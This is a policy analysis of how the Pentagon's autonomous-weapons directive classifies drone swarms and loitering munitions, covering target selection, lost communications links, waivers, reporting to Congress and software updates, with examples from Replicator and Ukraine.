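On the way, one of the drones spots a sixth landing craft a few kilometers behind the others. If the software adds it to the list and sends a drone to attack it, the swarm has selected a target that no operator chose. It doesn't matter that the sixth craft is of the same type as the other five, or that the software uses the same calculation to assign the drone. A swarm meant to do this is an autonomous weapon. To stay in the semi-autonomous class, the software would have to show the sixth craft to the officer and wait for an answer. (What the swarm should do if it cannot reach the officer is a separate problem.)

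The case is harder if the sixth craft was sailing with the others all along and the patrol aircraft missed it. An officer who ordered an attack on "that flotilla" has arguably selected all six, while one who tapped five symbols on a screen has selected five. The directive does not settle which description counts. The cautious solution is to fix the target list when the officer gives the order, so that any later addition needs a new decision, which takes little time if the link is working.

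Closing the target list does not prevent every mistake, because the software only estimates where each vessel is. If a landing craft passes close to a ferry, the software may start tracking the ferry instead, while still showing five targets. Under the directive, an attack on the ferry would be an unintended engagement. The mistake would not by itself make the swarm autonomous, because the semi-autonomous class depends on what the weapon is intended to engage.

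There would be more reason to let a swarm add targets by itself when it is defending a warship, because waiting for an operator to respond might take too long. If an operator could intervene, one of the directive's exemptions for supervised defense might apply. Admiral Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in November 2024 that he would want a system on "full auto" against incoming ballistic missiles, Defense One reported.

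### Bombs that release smaller weapons

Long before Replicator, the United States was using weapons that divide up a group of targets. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes them as two-stage munitions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) and gives the CBU-105 bomb as an example. An aircraft drops the bomb toward a group of armored vehicles that a person has selected. Over the group, the bomb releases 40 "skeets", small weapons that each use laser and infrared sensors to find and attack a vehicle. The military deployed the bomb in 1999 and used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

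No person decides which skeet hits which vehicle. Work writes that the department still considers such weapons semi-autonomous, because a human selects "the target or specific group of targets". That classification strongly supports treating the eight drones the same way. The drones are under closer control in one respect, because their software can keep track of which vessels they are attacking, while each skeet searches independently.

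But the precedent does not extend to the sixth vessel. According to Work, one CBU-105 covers an area of at most 1,500 by 500 feet, and its skeets can't fly off to look for tanks elsewhere. The small area largely keeps the attack on the selected group. Drones that can search for half an hour have no such physical limit, so their software has to restrict the attack to that group.

Work's account of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile that the Pentagon canceled in 2005, shows how much the search area matters. The missile could search 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times the area a CBU-105 covers, for any vehicle that matched its target library. Work classes it as autonomous. The department's leaders worried that a larger search area and a longer mission would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. A data link to an operator could have reduced that risk, but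 it would have added cost, and the enemy could have attacked the link.

The precedent calls for some caution because the military deployed the CBU-105 thirteen years before the directive existed. Nobody had to classify the weapon under the directive at the time, and Work applied the 2012 text to it retroactively. But the 2023 text makes his reading easier to defend because it gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group.

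### The drone, the swarm or the software

In the example, the eight drones and their software counted as one weapon. An official could also try to classify a single drone, or the software by itself, and might reach a different classification.

Each of the eight drones receives a position from the software, flies there and strikes. If the software has added the sixth vessel and sends a drone to attack it, that drone, considered alone, does not appear to be an autonomous weapon, because it did not select the target. But it isn't semi-autonomous either, because the target came from a program and the directive defines an operator as a person. Since the individual drone fits neither definition, it is probably the wrong thing to classify.

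The software alone is also hard to classify, because it carries no explosives and can run on a computer far from the fighting. Paragraph 1.1.b.(7) excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a company could argue that a program for assigning tasks is one of these, especially if it also manages supply boats and camera drones.

It makes most sense to classify the armed drones, software and the links between them as a single system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, where the phrase has long covered weapons together with the equipment and people needed to use them. The department already treats some combinations this way. Aegis, for example, joins a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Officials discuss its automatic mode as a feature of the whole system, and nobody argues that Aegis is exempt from the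 directive because separate components select the target and destroy it.

Classification is harder in practice because Replicator bought its software separately from its hardware. "We are buying this capability independently of the hardware systems," Kumar told a Defense One event in November 2024, and she expected the unit to keep upgrading the software and fitting it to "all manner of hardware systems". Under the directive, the organization buying a weapon records why it needs no senior review. Before the drone and software are combined, a service could truthfully record that its drone strikes only what an operator picks, and the software's buyer might decide that the software is not a weapon. The directive does require review when a modification turns an existing weapon into a non-exempt autonomous one, so combining them could trigger a review, but only if someone recognized that this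 was a modification.

### The proposal to classify the kill chain

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want the directive to cover this kind of software explicitly. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, but that people still apply the definition to "the thing that flies". Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and sets the time of a strike can also select and engage targets. Bondar and Mande would therefore count any "agent" that can do this without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

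They want the United States to quickly field software that selects targets, and warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They expect software to make these selections "soon". In a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike today, they write, a commander decides to attack, and three to six people work on a single drone.

The proposed definition would change less for a swarm of armed drones than it seems to. Once someone connects the software to the drones, the present directive probably covers it as part of the weapon system. The new wording would mainly rule out the argument that software is not a weapon, and let officials review the software before anyone had decided which drones it would command. That review would be limited because the reliability of an attack also depends on the drones' sensors, and the same software might be safe with one drone model and dangerous with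 another.

Bondar and Mande also argue, much more broadly, that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". For example, a program might find an enemy gun in satellite pictures and send its position to an artillery crew, who fire ordinary shells at it without checking. The directive does not cover that attack, because it excludes unguided munitions and the crew do the firing. The broader rule would cover the program, and there is a reasonable case for this because the crew may be exercising very little judgment. But it could also cover software that plans patrol routes or decides which unit gets ammunition first. Most of these systems would not be autonomous weapons, so they would not all need senior review, but the directive's rules on testing and operator controls were written for weapons and would fit some of them badly.

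Others, including Noah Tan in July 2026, have argued that the existing classes are sound, though Tan wanted more precise terms and worried about autonomy spread across a network. The flotilla example supports the existing classes. Its classification depended on whether a person had selected each vessel or the group it belonged to, and would have been the same whether the software ran on the drones, on a ship or in Nevada. Work applied the same test to the CBU-105.

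Tan's side has the stronger argument about definitions, but the CSIS proposal identifies a real problem with who applies them. Bondar and Mande want software that could, for example, let an Army reconnaissance drone direct a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. The Army would own the drone, the Navy would own the munition, and a third organization might own the software. The directive does not specify which of them should submit the combination for review. The Pentagon could solve most of this problem without a new definition of autonomy by adding a sentence that assigns that duty and confirms that software that gives targets to weapons is part of the weapon system.

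### Testing for behavior that nobody planned

Section 3 of the directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behavior arises from interactions among a system's parts, so it may not appear when testers test each part separately. The requirement applies even to the swarm sent against five selected vessels, which would be exempt from senior review.

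For example, a drone's report might reach the others several seconds late. The ship it detected has since moved, so the software lists two ships where there is one. It sends a second drone to the ship's old position, where the drone's seeker locks on to a fishing boat. Each drone has worked as designed, and testing one drone alone would not have revealed the fault. Public Citizen and its allies had this sort of unpredictability in mind when they singled out swarms in their March 2024 letter.

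The number of pairs of drones that can affect each other grows much faster than the number of drones. Four drones, the minimum for a Swarm Forge demonstration, form six pairs. A hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Replicator's software was meant to coordinate swarms of hundreds or thousands, so a successful flight with four is weak evidence about swarms of that size.

Swarm Forge also asks for swarms that work "in a non-deterministic manner", according to MeriTalk, so the same order may lead to different actions each time. Testers therefore have to repeat each trial many times to estimate how often something goes wrong. Even with no wrong attacks in 300 independent trials, they could be only about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in a hundred. Swarm Forge holds its "Crucible" events once a quarter, so most of those trials would have to be simulations.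 The directive encourages simulation, and the AI strategy includes a project, Ender's Foundry, to improve it. But a simulation can miss a fault like the late report if its designers assumed that messages always arrive on time.

The directive does not define emergent behavior or set a minimum amount of analysis, so much is left to the testers' judgment. No results of such an analysis for a Replicator swarm seem to be public. When Anduril described exercises to Defense One, it gave the numbers of drones, data feeds and sensor teams, but no error rates or accounts of anything unexpected. Kumar said that the Defense Innovation Unit would demonstrate the software with other Replicator systems, and called the short testing schedule a challenge.

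Testers have come under more pressure since then. The January 2026 strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow rapid experimentation and fielding. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy does not mention the directive or cancel its testing rules, but those rules are department policy, not statute, so the board could arguably waive the analysis of emergent behavior for a delayed swarm.

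## Whether the classification holds when communications are lost

A swarm that finds a sixth landing craft can stay in the semi-autonomous class if its software shows the vessel to an officer and waits for an answer. That works only while the officer can answer. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the connection, and a drone in this state, called lost link, does what it was programmed to do. The 2012 directive had a rule for this situation, but the 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence.

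### The sentence missing from the 2023 text

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 let the services buy semi-autonomous weapons without senior review. This applied to weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" only if they were designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

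The condition probably allowed exceptions. Under paragraph 4.d, an "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapon that fell outside 4.c.(1) could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it. A drone without the safeguard therefore needed senior review, even if its owners called it semi-autonomous.

It is less clear whether the rule covered loitering munitions. The 2012 glossary defined an unmanned platform as one with no operator on board, which fits a Switchblade 600. But paragraph 4.c.(1) lists platforms and munitions separately, so a service could have argued that a munition fired from a tube on the ground was neither aboard a platform nor a platform itself. That argument would have been harder for a Switchblade carried by a Reaper drone, as in the Army's test at Yuma.

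The 2023 text drops the lost-link sentence and removes the words "or semi-autonomous" from the review requirement, so only autonomous weapons go to the three officials. The two deletions are consistent, because the lost-link condition was the only one in 4.c.(1) that a semi-autonomous weapon could fail. The exemption now requires instead that the weapon have no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

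### Whether the deletion changed anything

Removing the old sentence may have changed nothing. A drone programmed to look for a new target when its link fails is designed to select targets without an operator, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs review. On this reading, the old sentence was redundant. A small change in the glossary supports this view. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a commander's decision. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to what a seeker does. This makes it harder to argue that a jammed drone hunting for tanks is only carrying out a selection that somebody else made.

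The alternative view is that a duty to build a safeguard gave way to a question about plans. Suppose a faulty software update makes a drone fall back on a search mode when its link drops, although the service never meant it to search. Under the 2012 rule this was a defective design, and a tester could have found the defect by switching off the radio during a trial. Under the 2023 text nobody intended the drone to work autonomously, so it arguably keeps its exemption. (The word "intended" causes the same trouble for search modes that a service has switched off.)

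A loss of communications would still count as a "failure". The old and new versions of the directive both list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and both require the services to design weapons that minimize its probability and consequences. But in 2023 the Department of Defense added that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The old version made no such allowance for drones that lost their links.

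A drone deliberately designed to search for targets after losing its link needs senior review on either view. The deletion matters for drones whose search is accidental or optional, and for those the text seems weaker than before. The 2012 rule required builders to provide a particular safeguard. Now the buyer records that it intends no autonomous use, and no paragraph expressly requires anyone to specify what the drone will do when its link fails.

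No official seems to have explained the deletion in public. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the new version was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. An official article by Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, likewise reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. An official did explain a different deletion to Human Rights Watch. The 2012 text had referred to "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties, and the official said that the department removed the word "control" "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking what it meant. Neither the organization's review nor Scharre's published notes discuss lost communications. Scharre said he would comment only on the most significant changes, and he may have thought that the new wording on modes served the same purpose as the deleted text.

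The closest thing to a reason came two years later, when Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the war in Ukraine among the grounds for the update. He wrote that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be useful, and necessary "given the way electronic warfare can disrupt remotely-piloted systems". That concern might well be a reason to remove a sentence that restricted jammed drones, but Horowitz does not mention the sentence. In January 2023 he had attributed the timing of the release to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. The drafters may have removed the sentence as part of routine editing.

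### When a weapon must give up

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the 2023 text still provides part of the protection in the deleted 2012 sentence. A weapon, even an exempt one, must stop or consult an operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended limits on time and area. The 2012 version of this rule limited only time, so the drafters tightened it while removing the other protection.

Losing its link does not by itself trigger a drone's duty to obtain operator input or end the engagement. If the duty arises while the link is down, the drone can only end the engagement. Suppose a commander tells a munition to attack a particular ship and to break off after ten minutes, and the link fails in the third minute. The munition can still finish within those limits, so it may continue until the ten minutes are up. But if the commander also intended the operator to approve the final dive,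 the munition can no longer do what the commander intended and must stop at once.

Because the commander sets the limits, loose limits would still permit a long search, with or without a communications link. The paragraph does not require a person to choose the target, so it can't replace the 2012 sentence.

An enemy that jams radio links may also jam satellite navigation, and a drone that cannot determine its position may not detect that it has left its permitted area. A time limit is more dependable than a geographic limit because a timer needs no outside signal.

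### Five programmed responses

The directive's definitions are enough to classify the main things a drone may do after losing its link, although the directive does not list them. The table covers drones that are semi-autonomous while their links work.

| Response to lost link | Who chooses what it attacks | Class | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | It attacks nothing | Semi-autonomous | A live warhead comes back toward friendly troops |
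| Loiter and wait | It attacks nothing while waiting | Semi-autonomous | Power runs out, so it needs a further instruction |
| Self-destruct | It attacks nothing | Semi-autonomous | The explosion harms whatever is nearby |
| Continue to the selected target | The operator, before the link failed | Semi-autonomous | Nobody can call off the strike |
| Search for a new target | The drone | Autonomous | It may attack something no person has examined |

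A weapon keeps its classification when it loses its communications link. The classification depends on what its owners intend it to do after that, which for a loitering drone means the whole sequence of instructions. A Switchblade 600 flies for a little over 40 minutes, so it cannot wait indefinitely. It is semi-autonomous if its last instruction is to crash in an empty field, but it is an autonomous weapon if it waits ten minutes for the link to return and then looks for a target by itself.

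When a weapon loses communications, continuing to the target its operator selected is the most useful response that keeps it classified as semi-autonomous. The 2012 sentence also allowed this, since it barred only attacks on targets that no operator had selected. According to Just Security, earlier Switchblade 600s could pursue a chosen target after losing their data connection. But the operator loses both the video and the ability to call off the strike, and so would not see a bus that stopped beside the targeted tank in the last minute.

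The line between continuing and searching can come down to one setting. Suppose the chosen tank drives behind a barn and the munition's tracker loses it. A few seconds later the software finds a tank of the same model on the far side. If the software may look only briefly and close to the last position, it is probably still following the tank that the operator picked. If it may accept any tank of that model within two kilometers, the service has in effect told it to search by type, which makes it autonomous. (In a swarm, handing a lost drone's task to another drone is different, because the target was already on the officer's list.)

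Losing the link can also affect whether a weapon qualifies for two exemptions for supervised weapons, which are separate from the semi-autonomous class. A gun on an uncrewed boat, or an interceptor that defends a base over a network, can avoid senior review only if an operator can stop it, even when the weapon fails. If jamming cuts the gun's only link and the gun keeps selecting targets, no operator can intervene. The gun therefore arguably qualifies only if it stops firing when it loses the link.

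That would leave the boat defenseless while an enemy was jamming it, perhaps as a prelude to attack. A service would have a good reason to let the gun keep firing, but it should then send the gun to senior review and make that case to the three officials. This problem hardly arose before 2023 because the exemption did not yet cover remotely supervised weapons.

### One ship after twenty minutes

The longer a munition has been out of contact, the harder it is to distinguish continuing to a selected target from searching for a new one. Suppose an operator selects a ship moving at 15 knots and the link fails before the munition has the ship in view. After 20 minutes, the ship could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. At an invented density of 0.05 other vessels per square nautical mile, that area would hold about four other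 vessels. If the munition could not tell ships apart and attacked one of the five at random, it would have an 80% chance of hitting the wrong one.

Recognition software improves these odds. If the software always recognizes the right ship but mistakes some share of the other vessels for it, the expected number of false matches is the number of other vessels multiplied by that share.

| Minutes since last sighting | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other vessels expected | False matches at a 10% error rate | False matches at a 1% error rate |
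|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 4.9 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 5 | 79 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The area grows with the square of the time, so halving the time removes three quarters of the false matches. If a service accepts one expected false match in every 20 attacks, the munition must stop searching about 7 minutes after the last sighting with a 10 percent error rate, but can continue for about 23 minutes with a 1 percent error rate.

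Shrinking the search area is a poor substitute for arriving sooner. If the munition arrives after 20 minutes and may search only within 2.5 nautical miles of the last position, it will meet about one other vessel instead of four. But if the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, there is only a one-in-four chance that it is inside the smaller one, and if it is outside, any match the munition finds is false.

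Real ships tend to hold their course, which would help the munition look in the right place. But recognition errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes one fishing boat for the target, it will probably make the same mistake with every boat of that design, and an enemy can add decoys. An error rate measured on an empty test range would therefore be little help in predicting the error rate in a busy strait.

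Whatever these numbers are, the munition remains semi-autonomous as long as its owners intend it to hit only the chosen ship and it meets the rule on lock-on-after-launch weapons. But a commander could use this kind of calculation to set the time limit that the weapon must stay within under paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b).

### Evidence from Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande call the link to the operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. They write that most of these machines crash or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link. They give no figure for drones lost to jamming. The vulnerability of the link is also one of their main reasons for wanting the United States to field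 autonomous weapons faster.

Both armies have looked for ways to operate without the link. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the Bumblebee, a drone supplied to Ukraine by companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. The directive would class this as semi-autonomous. Schmidt has a commercial interest in such drones and argues publicly that armies should rely on them, so performance claims that originate with his companies need some caution. Transformer reports that weapons of this kind have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled human pilots.

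The hardware a drone needs to recognize targets is cheap. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often use a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. A drone therefore stays in the semi-autonomous class because its software is programmed to wait for a person's choice, and the cost of a computer will do little to keep it there.

In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, rank targets with onboard vision and detonate on impact. If the operators picked particular groups of parked aircraft, the drones would be semi-autonomous under the directive even if every link had failed in the last minute.

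Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that searches for targets on its own. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly operate where jamming blocks radio control, and find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has examined Russian weapons closely, but as a party to the war it has reasons to emphasize how dangerous they are. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about the V2U. It first states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Neither account gives a hit rate or the number of V2Us in use, so it is hard to tell whether the drone reliably finds the right targets or merely attacks without a radio link.

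In an earlier case from Libya, a missing data link left a weapon's classification in dispute. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. The missing connection does not settle the dispute, because a drone can attack without one whether an operator chose the target beforehand or the drone chose it.

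For Replicator, the best response to jamming depends on where it starts. If it starts near the target, the operator has already seen and chosen what to hit, and the drone can finish the attack and still count as semi-autonomous. If the link fails long before the drone arrives, the operator may not have selected a target yet. Pacific distances make that more likely. Horowitz expects American forces there to fight without reliable communications, and Anduril promised that its Replicator software would coordinate machines even without them. When the link fails before a target is selected, a commander has to either give up the attack or let the drone search, so the pressure to abandon the semi-autonomous class will be greatest on these flights.

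### Judgment before launch

Horowitz argues that a weapon can attack without a communications link and still be under human judgment, because people exercise that judgment before they launch it. His example is a future air-to-air missile in a fight where communications do not work. A commander has authorized the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. The one difference he sees from the AIM-120, an existing air-to-air missile, is that the new seeker "is now smarter".

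His harder example is an uncrewed combat aircraft that a commander authorizes to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The aircraft finds the bombers and launches missiles at them. The commander remains accountable, and the software has been through the Pentagon's testing.

This argument has some support in law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, describes the "Rendulic Rule", which comes from a trial of German officers after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not by what turned out to be true. A commander can therefore act lawfully even if he cannot follow the weapon all the way to its target.

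But Horowitz is explaining how an autonomous weapon can meet the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment. Meeting that requirement does not make the weapon semi-autonomous. Unless the operator had chosen a particular aircraft or flight of aircraft, the missile in his example would select its own target and would need senior review, an exemption or a waiver. Horowitz does not claim otherwise, and he describes the review as a set of checks that any sound weapon should pass.

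The main objection is that an operator's judgment can become outdated before the weapon reaches the target. In Tan's example on land, tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. In the calculation above, the expected number of other vessels near the target rises from 0.25 after five minutes to almost four after twenty, although the operator's decision has not changed.

Whether anyone expected the link to fail also matters. The operator of Horowitz's missile never planned to look again, so he had to make the whole judgment before launch. Soldiers who use a Switchblade as the Army describes plan to decide after seeing the target through its cameras. If the enemy jams the munition on the way, the soldiers lose the chance to make that decision. Approval to send a munition to look at something should not automatically become approval to attack it.

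Horowitz might accept much of this. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a good deal of human oversight because it would meet so many different situations. A commander also can't plead ignorance under the Rendulic Rule if he lets a munition search a crowded strait for half an hour, because he knows before launch that the enemy may jam the link and that ships move. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a similar point about anti-tank weapons that might mistake construction vehicles for armor. Whether their use is lawful depends partly on the civilian vehicles that commanders should expect to find in the area.

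Human judgment before launch can therefore be enough, but only for a limited time and in a setting the commander understands. If a munition's communications link may fail, the commander would have to decide in advance what the munition should do without it and how long the choice of target stays valid.

### Bills that would restore a safeguard

In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff proposed restoring the deleted rule. His bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has a "Degraded communications safeguard" clause that closely follows the 2012 sentence. The clause would cover any weapon that "is, or is part of," an unmanned platform, which makes it much harder to argue that loitering munitions are exempt. It would also extend the safeguard to autonomous weapons.

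That extension would require engineers to stop an autonomous drone from selecting new targets whenever its link failed, even if three officials had approved the drone. A drone for the Pacific would then lose its main advantage over a remotely piloted one. Restoring the rule only for semi-autonomous weapons would restrict the military much less, because a service that wanted a drone to search for targets after losing its link could still have one by sending it to senior review.

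The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, repeats the rule on time and area. It would also exempt some weapons that no operator continuously monitors, if the Secretary of Defense reviewed them and found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and if no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. A weapon that worked well without a communications link could benefit from this exemption.

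The Senate Armed Services Committee used much of the Coons-Reed text in its draft defense bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, as published by govinfo, calls for the same, to the extent practicable, when weapons are "degraded, jammed, spoofed". This may not be practicable for a jammed drone in flight, because manual control needs the radio link that the jammer has cut. The drone's fail-safe has to be on board and can only carry out an instruction that somebody chose before launch.

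## Waivers, changes in the field and the rewriting of the directive

Software determines what a drone does when it is jammed, and a service can replace that software years after buying the drone. An update can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, which normally needs the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, and the department can rewrite the directive that requires it. Whether a drone needs the review may therefore change between its purchase and its use.

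### The waiver for urgent military need

Paragraph 4.2 of the directive lets any one of four officials ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. A service secretary or commander who wants a waiver has to persuade one of them to request it. The Department of Defense had set stricter terms for waivers in 2012.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, "and" Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, or for Research and Engineering, "or" Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
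| Who decides | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Grounds | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Legal review | A waiver cannot remove it | The waiver paragraph does not mention it |

The three officials who could request a waiver under the 2012 directive were the same three who reviewed the weapons. The directive joined their titles with "and", which probably meant that they had to ask together, though a lawyer could read it as letting each of them ask alone. If they had to ask together, an official who thought a drone unsafe could block a waiver by refusing to join the request. Since 2023, a Vice Chairman who wants a drone that the Under Secretary for Policy means to reject can ask the Deputy Secretary directly for a waiver. The new rule is faster, and it was odd to require all three reviewers to agree before anyone could skip getting their agreement. But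 a waiver can now bypass a reviewer's objection as well as a delay.

The change to legal review has a limited effect because a waiver still leaves one legal review in place. The 2023 waiver covers "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", which include the legal reviews that Section 4 requires before each approval. It does not cover Paragraph 2.9.c, which separately requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A waiver may still remove the General Counsel's part, because the Section 4 reviews require coordination with that office and Paragraph 2.9.c does not mention it. The other directives that Paragraph 2.9.c cites may involve the office anyway.

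A waiver also leaves in place the rules on testing, operator training, and limits on time and area. It removes the review by the three officials and the list of things they must verify, including the only item that expressly concerns risks to non-targets.

The directive does not define "urgent military need", and it doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to give written reasons, set an end date or send the weapon to review later. The missing definition could have mattered a good deal for Replicator, because the program was rushing to deter a war rather than fight one. One official could have argued that deterring China was urgent enough, and another could have answered that a deadline the department sets for itself does not create a military need. The 2012 phrase "operational need" fit the second view better, because it suggests forces with an operation under way or expected. The current wording,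 which drops "operational", makes the first view easier to defend.

### What Congress must be told

Congress has added three reporting duties since Replicator began, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes in its primer on autonomous weapons.

| Provision | What the department must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
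| Section 1066, act for fiscal 2025 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems | Every year through December 31, 2029 |
| Section 1061, act for fiscal 2026 | Any waiver under the directive | Whenever the department issues one |

The duty to report waivers to Congress, set out in Section 1061, became law in December 2025, four months after Replicator's deadline. If Hicks or her successor had waived the review for a Replicator weapon before December 2025, the section would not have required anyone to tell Congress at the time. The annual report might still have covered the weapon once the military deployed it.

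None of the three provisions, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, requires the department to report which weapons the services have found exempt as semi-autonomous. Congress therefore learns when the department waives a required review, but not necessarily when a service decides that no review is required. This gives a service in a hurry a small reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label, which, unlike a waiver, doesn't require the Deputy Secretary's signature or notice to Congress.

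The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would go further by requiring the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS.

### Updates that trigger a new review

The Department of Defense requires senior review when an update makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, unless one of the exemptions applies. It also requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that the three officials have already approved if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved.

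| Weapon | Update | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous munition | Recognizes more kinds of vehicle and shows them to the operator | No |
| Semi-autonomous munition | May attack vehicles it recognizes without waiting for the operator | Yes, unless a defensive exemption fits |
| Approved autonomous drone | Fixes a navigation fault | Probably not |
| Approved autonomous drone | Adds trucks to a target list of tanks | Probably, since many trucks are civilian |
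| Approved autonomous drone | Adapts it from open sea to cities | Almost certainly |

The directive's baseline for comparison is the weapon that officials approved, not the most recent version, but the directive does not define how large a difference is substantial. Suppose officials approve a drone that recognizes three models of tank, and engineers then add one type of vehicle every week. No single update looks important, but after ten weeks the drone can attack thirteen types, more than four times as many as the officials considered. The whole difference counts, so the service cannot avoid a review by making the change in small steps.

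When an exempt weapon is updated, there is no approved version to compare it with, only the service's record that the weapon did not need review. The directive does not expressly require a new record for each update. But its flow chart starts with any weapon proposed for fielding, "including a Modification of an Existing System", which implies that a changed weapon should go through the chart's questions again.

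An approved drone probably keeps its approval if an opponent invents a better decoy but the drone itself stays the same, because the rule on countermeasures applies to "modified versions". The service must still monitor whether new conditions call for more tests.

### How testers could detect the change

The directive's testing rules describe software using "operating states", such as searching or attacking, and a "state transition matrix", which shows how a system can move from one state to another. Part of the matrix for a simple loitering munition might look like this.

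| From | To search | To ask the operator | To attack | To break off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | **No before the update, yes after it** | Yes |
| Ask the operator | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |

Before the update, the munition can reach "attack" only with the operator's approval. The update makes the weapon autonomous by changing one entry in the matrix, without adding a state, sensor or explosive. A tester with the matrix would see the change at once, but one who only checked whether the munition still flew and hit its targets could miss it.

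The 2012 directive required testing the software after any change and testing every new or revised operating state. The 2023 version keeps most of these requirements but lets the Pentagon's director of operational testing decide how much testing each new state needs. Because the director has this discretion, the Congressional Research Service slightly overstates the requirement when it writes that any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the system to "go through testing and evaluation again".

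The directive does not expressly require testers to alert the three officials if they find a new path to "attack". The service that owns the weapon must submit it for review, and that service may also have asked for the update.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. This is sensible, because a weapon that engineers can't correct quickly is dangerous. But engineers who can correct a munition in a day can also add an autonomous mode to it just as quickly.

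### An update during a war

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit on a Pacific island has 100 semi-autonomous loitering munitions. Enemy jamming cuts the links to 60 of them before an operator has picked a target. Those 60 crash in the sea, and the other 40 attack landing craft. The maker offers an update that would let a munition search for landing craft by itself after losing its link. Based on the maker's trials, 45 of the 60 lost munitions would find and attack a landing craft, ten would find nothing, and five would attack something else. The commander could more than double the number of attacks on landing craft, from 40 to 85, but would have to accept five attacks on the wrong thing.

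The updated munition is meant to select targets, so it is an autonomous weapon and no longer exempt as a semi-autonomous one. No earlier approval covers it, because the three officials never reviewed it. The exemptions for supervised defense don't apply either, because an operator can't stop the munition once it has lost its only link.

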